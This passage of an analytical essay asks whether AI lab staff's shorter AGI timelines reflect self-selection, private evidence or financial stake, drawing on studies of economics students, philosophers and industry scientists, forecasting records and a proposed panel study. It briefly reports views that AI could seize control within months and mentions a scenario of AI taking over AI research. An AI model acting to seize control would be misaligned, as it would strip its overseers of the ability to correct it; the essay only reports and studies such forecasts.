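The OpenAI respondents worked at the company that trained the largest models of any organization in the table, yet they were much less pessimistic than the MIRI respondents. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing large models makes safety researchers afraid. Selection is a more natural explanation, since very pessimistic people had good reason to prefer a non-profit devoted to the danger over a company building the technology. Years of discussion among pessimistic colleagues may have added to the difference.

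The sample is small, and only five respondents said they worked at MIRI. A drastically worse future also includes outcomes in which nobody dies. Respondents may have given higher answers because they knew the person asking was pessimistic. Another survey that year, with 75 respondents and very few from MIRI, found a median estimate of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. The MIRI employee's survey also left out capabilities staff, so it can't show whether OpenAI's safety researchers were more worried than the colleagues who trained its models.

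### How departures change the average

Some of the people who received the 2021 survey had recently left OpenAI. Anthropic's founders, who believed unusually strongly in both scaling and safety, had left too. A larger group of safety staff left in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's project to control superhuman AI, both resigned that May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Longterm Wiki estimates that 14 of about 30 safety researchers left OpenAI during the year. It isn't a strong source, but its estimate is close to Daniel Kokotajlo's figure of "nearly half" for staff who had focused on long-term risks.

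Departures like these can change a lab's average risk estimate without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a lab has 30 safety staff with a mean estimate of 30% and 270 capabilities staff with a mean of 5%. The 14 safety staff who leave are more worried than the rest, with a mean of 40%. They all join a second lab, which already has 100 employees with a mean of 15%.

| Mean risk estimate | Before | After |
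|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at the first lab | 30% | 21% |
| Capabilities staff at the first lab | 5% | 5% |
| Everyone at the first lab | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Everyone at the second lab | 15% | 18% |

The gap between safety and capabilities staff at the first lab would have shrunk from 25 points to 16, while the gap between the two labs would have grown. Someone who surveyed the first lab twice might conclude that its safety staff had seen reassuring evidence. Something like this has probably happened at real labs. Leike and William Saunders both left OpenAI in 2024 and now work at Anthropic. Both signed the July statement, so their signatures count toward Anthropic's signing rate instead of OpenAI's.

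When worried capabilities staff leave a lab, the gap in concern between its safety and capabilities staff widens. Coxon's departure slightly lowered the average concern among the people who train Anthropic's models, which would make its safety staff look more unusual.

Famous resignations are a poor guide to which effect is larger. Lichtenberg notes that Coxon's post received more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. He attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres by September. Engineers who quit because they find their colleagues too pessimistic about AI may not post about it at all.

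New arrivals can have the same kind of effect. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. Axios quotes him as expecting humans to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment. His appointment raised the average level of concern among the people at the top of OpenAI, even if nobody already there had changed their mind.

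## How other fields have separated learning, self-selection and interest

Economists have long argued whether their subject makes students selfish or whether selfish students choose it. They have much better data on this than anyone has on AI researchers, because some universities recorded what students did before their first economics class. People have asked similar questions about philosophers who believe in God, toxicologists who work for chemical companies and doctors who test drugs for the manufacturer.

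### Are economists made or born?

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan paid students to play a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got $2, and if both defected, each got $1. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the other got nothing. Each player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the other did, but two cooperators earned more than two defectors.

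Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. More of the majors were men, who defected more often, but controlling for sex, year of study and the version of the game still left a gap of about 17 percentage points. The gap almost disappeared when players could promise to cooperate, even though nobody could enforce the promises.

A gap like this could have causes other than training, so Frank and colleagues looked for signs that training mattered. In the versions without promises, non-majors in their first two years defected 53.7% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those in their last two. For economics majors, the figures were 73.7% and 70.0%. Non-majors seemed to become more cooperative at university, while economics majors hardly changed. But the older and younger students were different people, and the 20-point gap between majors and non-majors in the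 first two years suggests that much of the difference was there early on.

The team also surveyed students in two introductory microeconomics classes and an astronomy class in September, then surveyed the same students again in December. The students estimated how likely they and others would be to report a billing error in their own favour, or to return a lost envelope containing $100. Answers most often became more cynical in the class taught by an economist who emphasised game theory, less often in the class taught by a specialist on Maoist China, and least often in the astronomy class. The two economics classes gave almost the same answers in September.

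This is better evidence, because it measures change within the same people. But the questions were hypothetical, and Frank and colleagues considered their evidence for an effect of training clearly weaker than their evidence for a gap. Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018), in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, point out that students who choose economics may also be unusually susceptible to what it teaches. Questioning people before and after a course accounts for their different starting points, but not for this difference in susceptibility.

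Others doubted that games and questionnaires measured selfishness at all. In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) left envelopes of money in classrooms. More came back from economics classes than from others, but the researchers couldn't tell who had picked up each envelope. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) accepted in their reply, *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, that the field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous. They still thought that economics teaches people to expect selfishness from others, and that people who expect a partner to defect will nearly always defect themselves.

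### Donations in Zurich

Every semester, students at the University of Zurich had to decide whether to give 7 Swiss francs to a fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) uses the university's records of 96,783 of these decisions, made by 28,586 students over five semesters. New students made their first decision before attending any lectures.

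| Stage of study | Economics students who gave to at least one fund | Other students who gave | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 68.0% | 72.8% | 4.7 |
| Basic stage (about two years) | 67.2% | 71.1% | 3.9 |
| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% | 13.9 |
| PhD | 61.3% | 60.6% | −0.7 |

Economics students were already less generous at their first decision, which must reflect selection, or at least something that happened before university. The jump in the main stage looks like an effect of training, but the second and third rows don't cover the same people, because many students fail the exam at the end of the basic stage. If economics made people selfish, the gap should also have been largest among PhD students, who have studied it longest.

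Most of the selection came from students who chose business over economics after the basic stage. During that stage, 61% of the future business students had given, compared with 73% of the future economists. The future economists were at least as generous as the average student, although they later studied far more economic theory than the business students did.

To remove the remaining differences between people, Frey and Meier compared each student's later decisions with the same student's earlier ones. This comparison can't use students who always gave or never gave, which left 7,129 people. An extra semester of economics had no statistically significant effect on their giving.

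In the same analysis, however, students in other subjects became more likely to give after their first decision, while economics students did not. Frey and Meier see no harm from economics in this, since the economics students' giving didn't fall. The 1993 study counted it against economics that majors failed to become more cooperative along with other students. By that standard, Frey and Meier's result could show a small effect of training. Which reading is right depends on whether economics students should be compared with their own past behavior or with how other students changed.

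The choice of comparison group matters too. On entering the main stage of their studies, business students became 7.5 percentage points less likely to give, relative to arts students, and veterinary students became 8 points less likely. Veterinary courses are unlikely to teach selfishness, so the drop among business students is weak evidence that business courses do.

### A different answer for non-majors

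*Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) used data on when University of Washington students took economics classes and whether they donated. *The Dismal Education* (Bauman, 2011) describes the data. Between 1999 and 2002, the registration website asked students each quarter for $3 for WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 for a group that lobbied for affordable tuition. In a typical quarter, about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For the tuition group, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

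Among the 8,743 students, taking economics classes had no significant negative effect on later giving by economics majors, but it reduced later giving by students who majored in something else. Bauman suggests that the non-majors suffered a "loss of innocence", while the majors had either lost theirs in high school or never had any.

Selection and training can therefore both have effects, but on different people. The students most attracted to a subject may change least when they study it, because they already think the way it teaches. A study that followed only economics majors would have found no effect from economics classes and missed their effect on other students.

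Critics of the study objected that declining to fund WashPIRG isn't selfish if you think it does harm. Bauman, in *discuss my ny times op ed here* on Stand-Up Economist, quotes the paper's concession that training might reduce such donations because students "become more educated". He thinks this is a less plausible reason to refuse the tuition group, which was meant to benefit students. The data can show that a class changed what students did, but not whether they had learned something true about the causes they stopped supporting.

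### Assigning the lesson at random

Random assignment addresses self-selection because participants don't choose what they are taught. Ifcher and Zarghamee had 276 students at Santa Clara University play several games for money, read one of three short lessons chosen at random, and play again. One lesson described how economists predict play by assuming that everyone is self-interested and maximises their own payment. The control lesson explained only how economists represent games.

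In the ultimatum game, one player offers a second player a share of $20, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. In the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse.

| Average behaviour | Self-interest lesson: before | After | Control lesson: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game | $8.76 | $4.70 | $8.37 | $7.76 |
| Offer in the dictator game | $4.89 | $3.11 | $5.07 | $4.72 |
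| Defections in a prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 82% | 63% | 74% |

The dictator result is the most interesting, because that game involves no strategy and the lesson didn't discuss it. The prisoner's dilemma result was only marginally significant, and the lesson had no clear effect in a fourth game about contributing to a shared pot. Students who had already studied economics or game theory tended to start out more selfish, but the lesson generally affected them as much as the others. This doesn't fit well with the idea that economics majors in Washington had no generosity left to lose.

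The students played again only minutes after reading the lesson, and Ifcher and Zarghamee don't know how long the effect lasts. The lesson's heading also presented it as advice on how to play games like the ones they had just played, so some students may have done what they thought the experimenter wanted. An experiment like this can show that an idea can change behaviour, but not that it explains much of the gap between real economists and other people.

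A whole semester of economics had less effect in a study at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2021), in *Does economics make you selfish?*, used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. If economics students' generosity falls from 5 to 4 on some scale while other students' falls from 6 to 5, the estimated effect of economics is zero.

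In *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024), 207 students in intermediate microeconomics and nutrition courses completed a survey and played games for money at the start and end of a semester. The economics students began with a much higher opinion of markets, and were slightly more right-wing and slightly less generous. Over the semester, the two groups changed by similar amounts, except that economics students may have become less opposed to restricting immigration. But students in an intermediate course have usually taken an introductory one. If the first course changes people, as the Washington results suggest, that change would have appeared here as selection.

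Yoav Goldstein and Matan Kolerman studied political views in a much larger sample, about 300,000 US students whose views were recorded when they entered college and when they graduated. Students on average became about seven percentage points more likely to call themselves liberal or far left, while economics and business majors changed little. As in Zurich, the effect of economics appears mainly as a lack of the change seen in other students. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does studying economics and business make students more conservative?* (2025), the effects of a student's field came from academic content and teaching, not from socialising or expected earnings. This is one of the few results that bear on both exposure and incentives, and it supports exposure as the explanation.

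### Why philosophers of religion believe in God

In a large survey of philosophers, about 70% accepted or leaned towards atheism, but 69% of the 101 specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. These specialists know the arguments about God best, so a believer could cite them as experts, just as people cite lab staff on AGI.

De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the subject and whether their beliefs had changed since they became philosophers. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, quotes De Cruz's finding that 17 respondents (12.2%) had gone from belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates who met philosophical objections, while 13 (9.4%) had gone from non-belief to belief.

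These percentages imply about 139 respondents, so the two changes together reduced the number of believers by four, or about 3% of the sample. If the answers are accurate, most of the theists must have believed before they started their training. Training can't then explain why so many specialists are theists, because it slightly reduced their number overall.

Rasmussen adds that most of the respondents were theists, so more people could lose their faith than gain it. Suppose 100 of the 139 had started as believers. Then 17% of the believers would have changed their minds, compared with 33% of the 39 non-believers. Theism would have lost more people than it gained, even though non-believers were about twice as likely to change their minds. One could argue from the same 30 people that studying the arguments favours belief or that it favours disbelief, depending on whether one compares rates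 or totals.

The survey relied on memories rather than measurements made before training. De Cruz warns that respondents may be unaware of some influences on them, and that philosophers like to see themselves as guided by reason, so they probably understate influences such as upbringing. She recruited respondents through a mailing list and blogs, and the survey covered only people still in the field. A philosopher who lost her faith might well have moved to another subject and so been missed.

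Selection also affects how people respond to evidence once they are in the field. De Cruz cites studies in which theists rated arguments for God's existence more highly, while atheists did the same for arguments against it. Two specialists who start with opposing views could read the same papers for twenty years and each become more confident in their own.

### Employers, sponsors and status

Research on risk experts started from a disagreement much like the one in AI. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed toxicologists and the public about chemicals. Toxicologists in industry tended to see chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities did. Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith found a similar pattern for nuclear waste in *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993). Scientists at universities generally saw greater risks than those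 at private laboratories or federal organisations, and life scientists saw greater risks than physicists and engineers.

Disciplines differ in their views of nuclear waste, so disagreements between the staff of different employers may not all be due to the employer. If a private laboratory hires mostly engineers and a university department hires mostly biologists, their staff would disagree even if nobody's salary had influenced them. Comparing engineers with engineers removes that problem. But an engineer who fears radiation may still avoid a job in the nuclear industry, and surveys taken at one time can't distinguish that choice from the effect of being paid by the industry.

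Medicine has stronger evidence about the influence of money, because researchers can compare published results instead of opinions. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined many earlier comparisons of drug and device studies in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results about a quarter more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions about a third more often. The usual checks on the quality of a study's methods didn't explain the difference.

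Some of this could be selection, because a company has good reason to pay for trials of drugs it expects to work. It can also choose a weak rival treatment as the comparison, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Sponsorship can therefore influence what a field appears to know even if every researcher in it is unbiased and reports honestly.

Status is easier to manipulate in an experiment than salary. In *Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds*, Javdani and Chang asked 2,735 economics students in ten countries to judge statements about economics. They randomly changed the named source of a statement from a mainstream figure to a non-mainstream one, or removed the name, and agreement fell. The statements were the same, so their content can't explain the drop. But trusting a respected source can be reasonable when you can't check a claim yourself, so the result doesn't prove the students irrational.

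In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance systems, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the people who produce technical knowledge are often less certain of it than people who are committed to the technology but only use the results. Outsiders who reject the technology, or favour a rival one, are also very uncertain, so confidence does not simply rise or fall with closeness to the work. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users sit in a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

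The engineers' doubts come from exposure, because they know which tests were messy and which assumptions they had to make. The users see a finished number and have reasons to believe it. "Insiders" can therefore include both the least and the most certain people, so averaging their views would hide the difference. If AI follows the same pattern, the staff who measure models may be less sure of the trend than executives who see only the chart.

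### Before entry, and before the event

The most informative of these studies measured people before they entered. Zurich's records made it possible to separate the gap at the first decision from what happened later, which no survey of graduates could have done. The studies also needed a comparison group who had chosen something else, because students change at university whatever they study, and records of the same individuals over time, so that dropouts weren't mistaken for changes of mind. Random assignment gave the clearest evidence of cause, but only for short lessons and labels, because researchers can't randomly assign people to careers.

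Even in Zurich's baseline, students from high schools with an economics focus were already 3.9 points less likely to give, and Frey and Meier couldn't tell whether the schools had changed them or attracted them. This problem is much worse for AI, because new lab staff may already have changed their minds while using public models, as the physicist Alex Lupsasca did before he joined OpenAI.

Comparison groups would also work less well. A nutrition student learns little microeconomics by accident, but a professor who never joins a lab still reads about new models. If lab staff and professors both shorten their timelines by five years after the same public breakthrough, difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero. That would be correct for the effect of working at a lab, but it wouldn't mean that neither group had learned anything.

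The biggest difference from other fields is that a forecast of AGI can't yet be checked. Researchers can repeat a drug trial without the manufacturer's money and see whether the drug still shows a benefit. But even if a study proved that a lab job had shortened an engineer's timeline, researchers couldn't tell whether the change had made her more accurate until AGI arrived or her predicted date passed without it.

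## Which groups forecast AI progress better, and whether outsiders caught up

Many predictions about AI test scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries can already be checked, unlike forecasts of AGI. In 2025 and 2026, most forecasters expected too little progress, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Researchers outside AI labs have moved toward shorter timelines since 2022, but nobody has tracked lab staff closely enough to show whether the gap between the two groups has closed.

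### What a good record can show

If lab staff forecast AI progress better than professors do, their opinions are informative and harder to attribute to money or wishful thinking. But accuracy doesn't show whether Mara, the lab researcher in the earlier examples, learned what she knows at work or knew it before she applied.

A good record over a short period can also be luck. Suppose Mara gives a 60% chance that a model will pass some test within a year, and Daniel, the professor, gives 20%. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a model passes, Mara's penalty is 0.16 and Daniel's is 0.64. If none does, hers is 0.36 and his is 0.04. In a year of fast progress, Mara will beat Daniel on nearly every question, even if she always says 60% and knows nothing that he doesn't.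 Adding questions about other tests doesn't help much to separate skill from luck if the results all depend on the same trend.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but forecasts would have been fairly accurate if they assumed that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

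| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems | Todd, who was more bullish than most | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
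| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from the AI Impacts survey described in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its median of 2054 was 28 years too late, but it still left some probability for 2026, so one early success doesn't prove that the researchers reasoned badly. LEAP's experts expected such a result sooner. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had given 7% for December 2027.

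Most of the forecasters who expected slower AI progress predicted no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. He had expected a rise from 10% to only about 12%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes. Neither correction required access to a lab, so at least some of the outsiders' error came from how they read public data.

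Company leaders have a much worse record if missing a deadline counts as being wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions that had come due by September 2026. Only one came true, which was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses were by company leaders. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five predictions are a very small sample, and the ledger collects the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than average. Its results are also compatible with Todd's, since a forecast that is a year too early misses its deadline but may still be much closer than one that is decades too late.

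Todd's ranking can't show whether lab staff forecast better than academics. His "AI experts" are mostly published researchers and the LEAP panel, few of whose members work at frontier labs. The company leaders didn't answer the same questions as everyone else. Todd had also argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had some stake in the result.

### Hard coding problems

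Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP's panel predicted the best score that AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030.

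How much the test's small size exaggerated the error depends on which score is used. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems. The four best models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 raised the total by only two. By that score, the error looks worse than it was. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, or eight problems, and it's hard to attribute an error that large to the small test.

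The institute found the same kind of error in its 2022 forecasting tournament. Subject experts and superforecasters, who are skilled at predicting other events, both underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

### Forecasters who already expected AGI soon

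A group with much shorter timelines did better. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, whom the website AI Digest had recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

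| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

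The 421 forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a lower score on the same test, even though he made his forecast at least six months later and for a date a year further off. This comparison covers only one benchmark, but it suggests that expecting rapid progress helped. Most of the 421 had probably never used an unreleased model, so their success is unlikely to have come from private evidence. Some of their errors came from misjudging how the labs would behave. On Cybench, many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, because a model that is good at security contests might also be good at attacks.

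Within the group, however, people with shorter timelines did not forecast better. The half that expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the half that expected it later, and was slightly less accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance. The median forecast was too high for one benchmark and too low for two others, so predicting higher scores probably helped on some questions and hurt on others.

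This result is easy to overstate. Since 90% of the group expected human-level AI by 2040, most of the people with "long" timelines expected it in the 2030s. The group included hardly any professors who expect it around 2070. Benchmark forecasts are also a poor test of why timelines differ, because two people can predict the same scores and still disagree by decades if only one of them thinks high scores mean AI can do real jobs.

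### The AI authors' 13-year shift

If the exposure explanation is right, outsiders should catch up with insiders' earlier views, and AI researchers in general have moved a long way. In the 2022 survey of people who publish at leading AI venues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the date had moved to 2047. AI Impacts notes that the forecast had shifted by only about a year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period.

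The two surveys asked different people mostly identical questions. The 2022 survey covered only two venues and had about 700 respondents, roughly a quarter of the number in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Such a bias can't easily explain a sudden change in forecasts unless the venues added in 2023 attract much more optimistic people. Different people also answered in 2016 and 2022, yet the forecast date hardly changed between those surveys.

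The direction of the shift fits the exposure explanation, but we can't judge how close outsiders came to lab staff's views because nobody surveyed lab staff in 2022. The founders are the only insiders with a clear record. In 2009, Shane Legg's mean estimate for human-level AI was 2028. By 2023, the AI authors' estimate had moved closer to his but was still almost two decades later. As the example of Mara and Daniel showed, public evidence moves outsiders whether selection or exposure caused the original gap.

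The researchers' risk estimates didn't rise as their timelines shortened. Their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 14% in 2022, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a lower mean of 9% for 2023. Seeing more capable models apparently persuaded many researchers that powerful AI was closer, but not that it was more dangerous.

### LEAP's repeated question

LEAP offers a better test because the same people answered twice. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists used forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale to predict how much AI would matter by 2040. On that scale, credit cards are a 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these average levels for people who answered both times.

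| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters ended up almost exactly where the experts had been nine months earlier, as expected if they were catching up. Their gap with the experts shrank from 0.36 points to 0.17. The public barely moved, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

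The superforecasters' move has other possible explanations. Murphy and colleagues published the panel's first results in November 2025, between the two rounds, so the superforecasters could have seen the experts' answers and moved toward them without learning anything new about AI. The experts moved too, which means they were also reacting to something they hadn't already known. The averages also hide a lot of movement in both directions, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

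On one question, the superforecasters already expected faster progress than the experts. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. In the spring 2026 round, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. If progress stays fast, Todd's ranking of the two groups could reverse.

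Both groups also predicted how high this measure would rise by the end of 2026, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3.4 hours among experts. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

### What one lab's data did to a forecast

METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the closest real case to Mara's private test result. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, had published regular forecasts before the investigation, so we can see what the evidence changed.

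The group was already known for short timelines. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by Todd's figures.

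The group's forecasts moved gradually at first. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a lab would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace a lab's best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all the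 authors expected it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change in their forecasts.

This strongly supports the premise that labs hold evidence that could change an informed outsider's mind. In August, when the group left its forecasts almost unchanged, Anthropic's private risk report already put the company's speed-up at just under twofold. The outsiders learned this roughly three months late. But nobody has published what Anthropic's staff expected in August, so it isn't clear that the outsiders were catching up with the staff.

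The update also depends heavily on one company, Anthropic. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the old one, and the low end would mean a much smaller update. Lifland and colleagues checked their result with several simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But one of these extends Anthropic's graph of how much of its research is automated, and another extends workers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too high. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its speed-up was temporary, several of the methods would be wrong for the same reason.

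Other people who follow AI closely reacted similarly. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano thinks AI could seize control within six to 12 months. It also describes many sceptics. The report they were all reacting to was public, so unequal access to it can't explain their remaining disagreement.

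### Risk estimates have no track record

A forecaster who predicts benchmarks and revenue accurately may still be poor at judging the risk of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts thought extinction from AI was much more likely than superforecasters did. Both groups had underestimated progress on the benchmarks, and that shared mistake is no reason to prefer either group's extinction estimate.

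Epoch AI's review contains the nearest thing to a scored risk forecast. The 421 forecasters predicted whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in several areas during 2025. They gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. On weapons, many forecasters had correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat, but they hadn't expected models to give so much help to people with only basic training. Even this worried group had therefore underestimated a dangerous ability. But the levels describe what a model could help someone do, not how likely anyone is to use it to kill people on a large scale.

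Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. If he means by 2100, a critic puts the chance at 1% over the same period, and the danger is the same every year, then Irving would give each year about a 99.1% chance of passing safely, and the critic about 99.99%. One safe year should therefore shift the odds that Irving rather than the critic is right by less than 1%. If the danger is concentrated in the few years after AGI arrives, safe years before then shift the odds even less.

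## Studies that could separate the three explanations

In her first week at a frontier lab, a new researcher typically gets access to unreleased models, a promise of shares and a new set of colleagues. If a year later she expects AGI sooner than researchers elsewhere do, any of these could be the reason, or she may have held that view before she applied. A single survey can't separate these possibilities, however many people answer it. A study would have to survey the same people several times and include people who get some of these things without the others.

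### A simple model

Suppose a study repeatedly asks people for the year by which they see a 50% chance of AGI. We can treat each answer as a sum:

answer = starting point + (a × access) + (s × stake) + shared events + noise

- The starting point reflects a person's temperament, training and earlier reading. The model assumes that it never changes. Selection means that people who join labs have earlier starting points than people who don't.
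- Access is 1 for people who see unreleased models and internal results and hear colleagues discuss them, and 0 for everyone else. The number a is how many years access adds to the answer, so it is negative if access makes AGI seem nearer.
- Stake is 1 for people who own shares in a lab and 0 for everyone else, and s is how many years owning them adds.
- Shared events, such as the public release of a striking model, move everyone's answer by the same number of years.
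- Noise covers everything else, including careless answers.

Subtracting a person's first answer from her second removes her starting point, which is part of both. Subtracting the average change among people who never joined a lab then removes the effect of shared events. This leaves a + s, the combined effect of access and stake.

### Splitting a seven-year gap

The dates in this example are invented.

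| | Before the recruits joined | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits to a lab | 2040 | 2034 | 6 years earlier |
| Comparable academics | 2045 | 2041 | 4 years earlier |
| Gap | 5 years | 7 years | 2 years wider |

The academics' dates moved by four years even though they didn't take lab jobs, so under the model, four of the recruits' six years come from shared events and two from the job. Five years of the final seven-year gap existed before anyone joined a lab, and the other two arose afterwards. Recruits asked how much their views had changed could truthfully have said six years, three times the effect of the job.

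This calculation assumes that without the job, the recruits' dates would have moved as much as the academics' did. That may be false, because people whose timelines are already shrinking quickly are especially likely to apply. Suppose an earlier survey, two years before the recruits joined, had found dates of 2044 for them and 2047 for the academics. The gap would then have grown from three years to five before anyone changed jobs. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached seven years anyway, and the job would explain none of the increase. A study therefore needs at least two surveys before people join.

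The academics may also learn some of what the recruits learn, for example from friends at the lab. Their dates would then move too, and the study would underestimate the effect of access. Temperament may not explain all of the earlier five-year gap, since some recruits may have changed their minds after using public models.

Some people may join a lab because they expect it to change their minds. A student who suspects that insiders know something outsiders don't may take the job to find out, and she is probably easier to persuade than a professor who would never apply. The study would then correctly measure how much the job changed the views of the people who took it, but it would overestimate how much the job would change the professor's views.

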